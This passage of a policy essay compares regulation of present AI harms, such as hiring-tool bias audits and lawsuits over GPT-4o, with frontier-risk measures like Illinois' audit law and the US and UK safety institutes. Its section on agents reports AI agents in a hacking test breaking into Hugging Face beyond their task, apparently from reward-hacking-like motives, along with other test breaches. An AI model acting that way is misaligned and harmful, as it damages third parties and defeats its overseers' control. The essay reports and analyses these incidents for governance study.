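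A second suit makes a more specific allegation of haste. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the mother's estate alleges that Altman "personally overrode safety objections" and that Microsoft approved the 2024 release knowing that OpenAI had cut short its safety testing. The plaintiffs are seeking damages and have yet to prove these claims.

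In late January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 such cases, including Raine, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026); National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) gives the number as 12. Coordination lets one court manage the evidence and legal questions the cases share, but it does not decide whether ChatGPT harmed anyone. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits on 16 October. Accounts of the litigation up to then report no verdict in Raine and no ruling on whether its allegations are true.

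The Raine case supports the race explanation only if competition shortened the testing, longer testing would probably have found the fault, and the fault contributed to the death. Employees' accounts support the first claim. OpenAI disputes that its product caused the death. The second claim is the hardest to establish because it depends on what OpenAI would have tested for with more time.

A verdict for the family might not settle any of this. The coordinated cases rest on traditional product liability, under which a product can be defective whatever its maker's motive for releasing it. The allegation about engagement suggests a motive other than competition, since any company that profits from long conversations has a reason to prolong them, whether or not it is racing competitors.

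The family of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, alleges that GPT-4o coached her off her medication. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the family's lawyers note that OpenAI's published rules for its models let no user override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but give less authority to the guidance against regulated medical advice. If they are right, OpenAI knew how to set a firm limit and chose to set one for copyright but not for medical advice, and more time before the launch would not have changed that choice.

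### Agents that attacked real systems

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking abilities, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called the group a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for its success. He added that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei described the economic damage as minimal.

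METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, investigated and judged in its August report that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by finding out how the test's scoring worked. That resembles the reward hacking that safety researchers described in 2016, when the systems that did it were far less capable. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

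These explanations concern what the agents were trying to do and how developers had set up the tests, and neither establishes that the developers were rushing. Haste may lead to a misconfigured test, but developers who take their time also make such mistakes. Amodei comes closest to connecting the incidents with speed. He argues, in a part of the essay summarised in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that a slower pace would let laboratories reach greater "operational excellence". This suggests that they now move too fast to run their operations as well as they should, but it is a judgement about the industry rather than these particular incidents, and he is promoting a policy.

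The harm also arose at a different stage than in the GPT-4o suits, where plaintiffs say that OpenAI tested too little before releasing the product. In July 2026 the agents caused harm during the test itself, and more testing under the same conditions would have given them more chances to do so. The test lacked secure containment. Competition can weaken both testing and containment by putting developers under time pressure, but a law requiring longer testing before release would not by itself have protected Hugging Face.

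### The calls to slow down

Late that July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprinted it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warned that AI which automates AI research might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Amodei and Leike, who now works at Anthropic, signed it.

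Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, but all would do better if everyone held back. The comparison is a little too strong, because a company can evidently stop for a while after an embarrassing failure, though stopping before one is harder. According to Mowshowitz, Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI had at least partly halted work to deal with its models' misbehaviour.

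The letter names no present harm. It refers to "emerging risks", and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, complained that the public would take this to mean agents that break into other companies, while the signatories meant machines that escape control and displace people. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and right, because it let people who disagreed about the danger sign the same letter. Neither reading covers discrimination, surveillance or harm to vulnerable users. The employees' letter of 2024 had at least named misinformation and inequality.

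Amodei's September essay is a little broader. He lists loss of control, the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption, and writes that a commercial "race to the bottom" can worsen these risks. Economic disruption overlaps with a present worry, since Americans were already souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres before extinction entered the mainstream conversation, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* noted that month. But the essay's main remedies target the most capable systems. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global arrangement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal.

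He writes that the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause made little sense because models then were incapable of significant deception, manipulation or cyberattacks, so nobody could have used the extra time well. This is a reasonable answer if the time was for research on controlling agents. A critic from AI ethics could name other uses, such as studying what happens when lonely or suicidal people talk to a chatbot for months. OpenAI released GPT-4o less than a year after the pause would have ended.

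In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Risk assessments and audits could in principle cover harm to users. But a speed limit on new capabilities could not have withdrawn a model already on sale, such as GPT-4o, which stayed in the consumer app for 21 months, until February 2026.

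### Whether "race" is an excuse

Critics of the AI industry have long distrusted talk of a race. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, has argued that companies invoke a race with China to fend off regulation at home. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that anyone who thinks a country should race to build artificial general intelligence has a reason to avoid rules that slow its own developers and to hinder foreign ones. The paper argues that the case for racing faces severe difficulties even for someone who shares many of its premises and cares only about national self-interest.

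In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), Dave Karpf makes a milder objection to Amodei. He agrees that competition makes serious harm more likely, and calls a race among "unencumbered tech companies" a recipe for the worst outcomes, but he objects to letting the competitors set the terms. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei concedes part of this in his November essay, where he writes that a company has more influence on others' safety practices when it leads, but that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

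The charge that companies use the race as an excuse does not fit the July letter well, since its signatories cited competition to ask for government involvement. It is a stronger objection to the claim that competition leaves a company no choice. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, how much safety the leader gives up depends on e, which measures how bad a team considers losing to a rival, and that is partly a matter of attitude. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that any slowdown must preserve the American lead. There may be good reasons for that view, but someone who holds it has a high e, and so accepts more risk than someone who would find a rival's success acceptable.

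Governments can also hold back a release, even when competitors are close behind. In 2026 export controls took two of Anthropic's models out of service for several weeks, Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another model after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. The officials acted because of what these models could do. A rule based on capabilities doesn't protect against a model like GPT-4o, whose alleged danger lay in how it spoke to people who trusted it.

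## Audits and transparency: a hiring law beside the frontier laws

In the Dutch and hospital cases, outside audits had better support than any other remedy, and people in both communities ask for them. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), including Brauner, summed up the "address both" reply in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by writing that present and emerging risks "often share similar mechanisms, patterns, and solutions". Two American laws make it possible to check the claim about shared solutions. Since 2023 New York City has required employers to commission bias audits of their hiring software, and from 2028 Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire outside auditors every year.

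### What a bias audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and applied since July 2023, covers software that scores or selects candidates for jobs and promotions. The law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three main duties. An employer must engage an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it will use such a tool to evaluate them. Each violation can cost up to $1,500 per day.

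Under the *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, the auditor groups applicants by sex and by race or ethnicity and calculates each group's selection rate, the share of the group that the tool moves forward. The auditor then divides that rate by the rate of the most selected group to get the impact ratio. If a tool moves forward 40 of every 100 men and 28 of every 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.28 ÷ 0.40, or 0.70.

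US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, a convention called the four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces many workplace civil rights laws, calls it only a rule of thumb. New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum. It requires an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.70 to publish the figure but lets the employer keep using the tool.

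Some tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss a disparity at the employer's actual cutoff. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, two groups could have equal shares above the median while one of them gets almost no interviews.

An audit designed for one kind of present harm can miss another. The impact ratio, for example, would also have missed the bias against Black patients in the hospital algorithm. Black patients were about 12% of the patients in that study and 17.7% of those the algorithm put forward, so it selected them at roughly one and a half times the rate of white patients. An auditor using New York's method would have found no disadvantage to Black patients, because the impact ratio doesn't account for how sick each group is.

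### Missing audits, missing data and weak enforcement

*Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), is the fullest study of the law's results. They spent hundreds of hours searching for audits, since they knew of no public collection kept by the city, and some employers overwrote the previous year's audit with the new one. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, but according to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

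The other companies did not necessarily break the law. The duty applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, for instance because the employer gives its output more weight than any other criterion, and employers have wide latitude to decide whether theirs does. In an earlier search, Wright and colleagues had found only 13 audit reports. They used the term "null compliance" for the problem that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether a company ignored the law or concluded that it was exempt.

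Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex. The published ratios may also be unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. For example, if 36 of 100 applicants in one group advance and 40 of 100 in another, the first group's ratio is 0.90, well above 0.8. But if the tool also rejected 20 applicants whose race nobody recorded, and all of them belonged to the first group, that group's selection rate would be 36 ÷ 120, or 30%, and its ratio would be 0.75.

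The researchers did this calculation for every group where the audits gave enough information, and found that 70% of the ratios could have fallen below 0.8. They acknowledged that the assumption is extreme, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

Some audits had little connection with real hiring. When an employer has too little data, the city allows invented test data, and some auditors had generated applicants' scores at random. The city also allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had all posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and Gerchick and colleagues thought it likely that these reports included results from the same analyses. A job seeker who reads such a report may learn very little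 about how that employer's own applicants fared.

Enforcement was weaker still. The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. Auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

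The hiring law revealed some disparities, but only at employers that chose to treat themselves as covered. A frontier law that defines the developers it covers by size could avoid that weakness, but a passive regulator could still undermine it.

### What an auditor would check at a frontier developer

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law borrows much from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* it is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recounts that New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped from the RAISE Act after months of negotiations under heavy industry influence. Technology lobbyists also fought hard against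 the Illinois bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The Act defines that risk narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

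The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. It is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, although the developer can require it to read them on the premises and can limit note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and how good the developer's internal controls are. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

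The Act requires a developer to follow its own framework, but the developer decides when a capability counts as dangerous. An auditor can therefore catch a company that breaks its commitments, but has fewer grounds to fault one that commits to little. New York City's law instead sets the measure and leaves employers free to score badly on it. Neither law specifies how good a result has to be.

Bengio and colleagues want much deeper access. They would require frontier developers to give external auditors on-site and "white-box" access (to a model's inner workings) from the start of development, and to let them train the model further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines a frontier AI audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using non-public information.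 It proposes four levels of assurance, the highest of which would hold up even if a developer tried to deceive its auditors. Measuring companies against outside standards would close the gap that Illinois leaves, but those standards still have to be written.

The Illinois audit would not cover the Dutch scorecard or the hospital algorithm, and any compute threshold would exclude them too. The audit also offers little to users of large models. Adam Raine's death is outside the definition because it concerns one person, and because encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts, which his parents allege, is not on the list of dangerous conduct. Thirteen such lawsuits taken together would still fall outside it because they do not concern a single incident.

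The Act is more useful in the case of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A developer's framework must cover risks from its internal use of models, including models that get around oversight, so an auditor would have reason to examine how the company contains its tests. But the developer might not have had to report the attack. Most of the Act's reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the remaining kind occurs only when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The Act's terms are therefore narrow even for people who worry mainly about loss of control.

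### What the two audits have in common

| | Hiring tools: Local Law 144 | Frontier developers: Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Independent auditor, every year | Independent auditor, every year, with no financial ties and no payment by result |
| Access | City rules leave the auditor to settle it | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules |
| Publication | Summary on the employer's website | Summary and redacted report on the developer's website |
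| Protection for people who report problems | Not among the main duties; the public can complain to the city | Whistleblower protection for staff who handle safety incidents |
| Object | A tool as employers use it | A company's safety framework and internal controls |
| Metric | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios | Substantial compliance, including with the company's own framework |
| Trigger | Use of the tool in hiring or promotion | Training computation and revenue |
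| Who is protected | Candidates, by sex and by race or ethnicity | The public, against large disasters |

The hiring law and the frontier laws overlap most clearly on independence and publication. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules leave auditors or standards bodies to decide how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Illinois handles access fairly well, and New York could copy its approach. In this respect, the newer law on catastrophic risk could improve the older law on present harms, as one would expect if the "address both" reply is right.

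The rows on object, metric, trigger and protection have no such overlap. Someone who can calculate impact ratios does not necessarily know how to judge a company's defences against model theft, and funding one skill does little for the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the ethics and safety literatures share concerns about transparency and inadequate governance, but the same concern can produce separate statutes and professions. DLA Piper (2026) made a small slip that illustrates this separation when, in July 2026, it called the Illinois Act the only American AI law with a third-party audit requirement, six months after explaining New York City's audit requirement to employers.

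Illinois also has a law on present harms. Since January 2026, according to the National Law Review (2026), amendments to its Human Rights Act have banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to give notice when they use it. Illinois has thus addressed both kinds of harm, but it requires a yearly outside audit only for catastrophic risk.

California's two bills of September 2026 come closer to a common remedy. CIO Dive reported that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, and that SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems and models for compliance with state law. A California Assembly committee's analysis described these organisations as "super-auditors", able to judge whether a system exceeds the legal minimum. Under the June version of AB 1405, according to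 CalMatters, registered auditors may not retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing, and the responsible agency can remove violators from the registry.

Auditors of hiring tools and of frontier models could both use such a registry, and clients of both need to know that an auditor is honest. Which auditors benefit will depend on who commissions audits. The signs so far point towards safety audits. AI safety groups backed SB 813, technology trade associations opposed it, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, presented it as a response to "real threats to humanity". A civil rights agency could still use the registry, but it would need a law that requires the audit and staff to read the results.

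### What companies disclose without an audit

Audits matter less where companies publish the relevant facts themselves. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, rates leading developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, the models themselves and how the models are used. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. That year IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may be due to harder questions, since the researchers added indicators on how companies acquire data and monitor use.

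Companies were most secretive about training data, the computing power used in training, and what happens once people use the models. This secrecy hurts both communities. Researchers need the training data to trace a model's biases to their source and check whose work a company took, and officials need the computing figures to tell who has crossed a threshold like the one in Illinois. Information about use would help people find out how often a chatbot harms vulnerable people or assists an attacker. A general duty to disclose these three things is a better example of a common remedy than the audits are, because the same document would serve different readers.

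The argument weakens when the information is dangerous or commercially valuable. Job candidates can use a bias audit only if they can read it, but a published account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen could help someone else do the same. Illinois therefore exempts unredacted audits and reports of safety incidents from its freedom of information law. A redacted report may reassure a regulator but would do little for an outside critic, and companies have an obvious reason to redact more than safety requires.

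### Remedies that conflict

So far the frontier measures have mostly missed present harms, and other proposals against catastrophe could make some of those harms worse. In its reply to the pause letter, DAIR listed the concentration of power in a few hands among the harms already under way, and several of these proposals would limit who can build or possess advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, halt it if necessary, and require security that can withstand state-level hackers. A developer could not meet that security requirement with an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters.

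The best-known case against such measures is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan had also replied to the extinction statement in 2023, with Lazar and Howard. He and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They see licensing and limits on open-weight models as attempts at nonproliferation, or keeping a dangerous technology in few hands, and argue that this approach suits AI badly. Because the knowledge is already widespread and each level of capability becomes cheaper to reach, governments would have to keep tightening the controls. A few companies would also gain power over everyone who depends on their models, and a flaw in one model could spread through every product built on it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, strengthening society's defences where attacks would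 occur, for example by finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

Restricting open weights would also directly hurt research on present harms. Anyone can test a downloaded model for bias without asking its developer, and can repeat the test after the developer has withdrawn the model.

Bengio and colleagues anticipate part of the objection by naming AI "in the hands of a few powerful actors" as a danger in itself. They would concentrate scrutiny on the few most powerful systems, trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research from undue bureaucracy. A safety researcher can add that nobody can recall published weights, so if a model turns out to help people make pathogens, the mistake is permanent. Resilience works for harms that a society can survive and learn from. The main disagreement is over whether AI could cause another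 kind of harm, and how soon, which neither position on openness settles.

The answer works for compute thresholds of the Illinois type. With a revenue floor of $500 million, the largest companies bear the audit costs, and start-ups and universities bear none. The answer is less convincing for licensing. Bengio and colleagues want developers to bear the burden of proving that their plans keep risks acceptable, and today's leading companies can best afford to produce that proof and argue with officials about it. Exempting small models does not help a newcomer that wants to compete at the frontier. The conflict over open weights is narrow at first but could widen, because a threshold set at a fixed number of computing operations will cover more models as computing gets cheaper.

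People concerned about catastrophic AI harms can also disagree about how fast to move. Those who fear that AI will escape control usually want developers to slow down, while those who mainly fear that the wrong person or government will use it may conclude the opposite. The head of a laboratory who expects rivals to abuse powerful AI, and thinks the laboratory is more responsible, has a reason to get there first. The laboratory would then advance quickly in private and release only enough to raise money. Fear of misuse leads to this strategy only when combined with the belief that one's own side can be trusted. Together they have the same effect as high enmity in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader takes fewer precautions.

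Auditing, licensing and protecting model weights help against both misuse and loss of control, so the two fears conflict mainly over speed. But if laboratories race in private, checks that begin at release come too late. Illinois partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Outside inspection might also weaken the motive for racing, because a laboratory that can verify its rivals' precautions has less excuse for believing that it alone can be trusted. That would require the rivals to have auditors too, and Illinois auditors cannot inspect laboratories in China.

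## Two government mandates: the US order of 2023 and the UK institute

New York's hiring law and the Illinois audit law each deal with one kind of harm. In the autumn of 2023 the US and British governments each adopted a mandate that covered both present and catastrophic harms. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, and that week the British government launched its AI Safety Institute and hosted the summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration. By February 2025 voters had replaced both governments, and their successors had revoked the US order and narrowed the UK institute's mandate.

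### What the order required

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and any later president can revoke it. Biden began *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) by listing fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation as dangers of AI alongside risks to national security. He then set out eight principles, including that AI must be safe and secure, that workers need a say in how it changes their jobs, and that his administration would not tolerate its use against people who already face discrimination.

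The section on safety and security contained the strictest duties. Biden gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Developers had to describe their training runs, say who held their models' trained parameters and how they protected them, and hand over red-team results. The reporting threshold was initially 10²⁶ operations of training compute, the figure Illinois later used, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report it. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than twelve days.

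These duties applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that are good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Biden's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

Red teaming, which Tokson and colleagues would recommend a year later for both kinds of harm, shows how a shared remedy can narrow when officials put it into practice. The order's definition covers a search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as well as for dangerous behaviour. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, still had to write guidelines for the tests. Until it did, developers had to report only tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence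 over real or virtual events, and models that copy themselves, not tests for discrimination.

In the sections on workers and civil rights, Biden gave orders only to officials, who had to hold meetings and write reports, plans and guidance. He could encourage but not order independent regulators, such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to take part. The table compares some of the main tasks with what agencies had delivered a year later. The deadlines run from the day Biden signed the order. The results come from the White House (2024) fact sheet for the order's first anniversary and a summary by Axios (2024).

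| Section | Agency | Task | Deadline | Delivered by October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Commerce | Require reports from developers of the largest models | 90 days | Reports on tests, training plans and clusters |
| Safety | NIST | Guidelines for testing models and managing the risks of generative AI | 270 days | Frameworks for generative AI and dual-use models |
| Safety | Energy | Tools to test models for nuclear, chemical and biological threats | 270 days | Larger testbeds, already in use for nuclear risks |
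| Workers | Labor | Principles and best practices for employers | 180 days | Principles, with two guidance documents |
| Civil rights | Health and Human Services | Plan for automated systems in benefits that states administer | 180 days | Plan with guidelines |
| Civil rights | Agriculture | Guidance on such systems in food assistance and similar programmes | 180 days | Framework for state and local governments |
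| Civil rights | Labor | Guidance to federal contractors on AI in hiring | 365 days | Guidance |
| Civil rights | Attorney General | Report on AI in criminal justice | 365 days | Report to the president |

The White House claimed that agencies had completed on time all of the more than 100 actions due in the first year. This was the administration's own count, six days before an election, and it measures documents and meetings more than effects on people. Still, the civil rights half of the order set specific requirements. The Departments of Health and Agriculture had to address the problems that Dutch parents had faced, through measures including notice that an automated system was involved, checks for unjust denials, and appeals to a human reviewer. Agriculture's guidance also had to allow audits of the logic behind individual decisions.

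The order addressed present harms mostly through guidance, which can tell a state agency how to run its software well but does not by itself give a family that has lost its benefits a new claim in court. Developers of the largest models faced a legal duty to report. Part of this difference reflects existing law, because employers and landlords were already subject to discrimination statutes that guidance could explain, while no federal statute dealt with frontier models. A few measures for present harms were binding. The health department finalised a rule that requires health care providers to look for and reduce discrimination in the decision tools they use, which could cover an algorithm like the one that passed over sicker Black patients. The president's budget office required federal agencies to test and monitor any AI that could affect people's rights or safety.

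### Revocation, and an institute with three names

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (notes to the US Code in CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). In another order that month, he told officials to immediately review everything agencies had done under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025).

Revoking the order weakened both halves of it. The reporting duty had rested on Biden's instruction to Commerce, and the department had only recently tried to put it on a firmer basis through a proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the rule would have required companies to report every quarter on their plans for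 the next six months. As a proposal, it was not binding. Among the measures on present harms, final regulations backed by their own statutes, such as the health department's, did not lapse with the order, though a new administration can rewrite them. Guidance was more vulnerable because an agency can usually withdraw it without a lengthy procedure.

The US AI Safety Institute outlasted the order. Vice-President Kamala Harris had announced it at the British summit as a new body within the Commerce Department, where it was part of NIST. By late 2024 it had agreements with two leading developers to test their models before release. Its work with outside researchers changed first. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST, in new instructions to the institute's research partners, had removed terms used by both research communities (AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness) from the skills it wanted,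 and had asked the partners to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". The earlier instructions had encouraged work on the problem of models that discriminate by race, sex or age.

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). MeriTalk quotes him complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the centre would instead concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and look for foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in the government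 for testing.

Carvao (2025), writing that July, saw the change of name as part of the government's shift from one vision of AI governance, concerned with long-term risk and public accountability, to another that puts innovation, speed and competitiveness first. In his account, long-term risk and accountability lost out together, although critics of the catastrophe warnings usually describe them as rivals.

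The US government returned to testing frontier models a year later. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its model Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The announcement alarmed officials, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), and on 2 June Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit their most powerful models to the government up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but the White House postponed the signing over fears for American competitiveness. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

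Trump's order is much narrower than Biden's. Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models* describes a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and deadlines for hardening government systems. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reported that OpenAI went further on the day of the signing, calling for compulsory testing by CAISI, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder added that compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies.

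The body that would do the testing is in poor shape. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after Trump told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", an instruction summarised in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, according to an Associated Press report of 8 November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

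The centre still publishes some of its work through partners. In October Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a benchmark it had built with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The benchmark has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it and found that they often answered questions even after recognising them as potentially dangerous. The benchmark is careful work on one catastrophic risk, but it does not address present harms such as unfair rejection by a hiring tool.

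It is now also unclear who directs the centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, wrote that staff already report there informally. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre influence and money. Both may be right, but outsiders have little means of noticing interference at an evaluator that does not publish.

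### The British institute

When the British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised to examine the whole range of risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI. The institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had set up that year with £100 million. According to the Associated Press, the American centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British budget, which would put the institute's current funding at roughly $80 million a year.

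On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous summer, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, first on ways to stop people from using AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess frontier AI.

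The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and for economic growth. Another unit of Kyle's department negotiated the agreement, but it gave the department a commercial interest in a company whose models its own institute tests.

Critics objected at once. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, was among those alarmed that the remit no longer included bias (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The AI Now Institute (2025) objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory, also announced then, which it saw as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. It argued that the models' own cyber vulnerabilities make that use a threat to national security. On this argument, the new remit could fail even at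 security, the task its name describes.

Ministers and the institute replied that little had changed. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security". In a written statement to Parliament, Kyle said the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. He added that its work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", and that his department dealt with those matters. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) again described the focus as serious risks with security implications.

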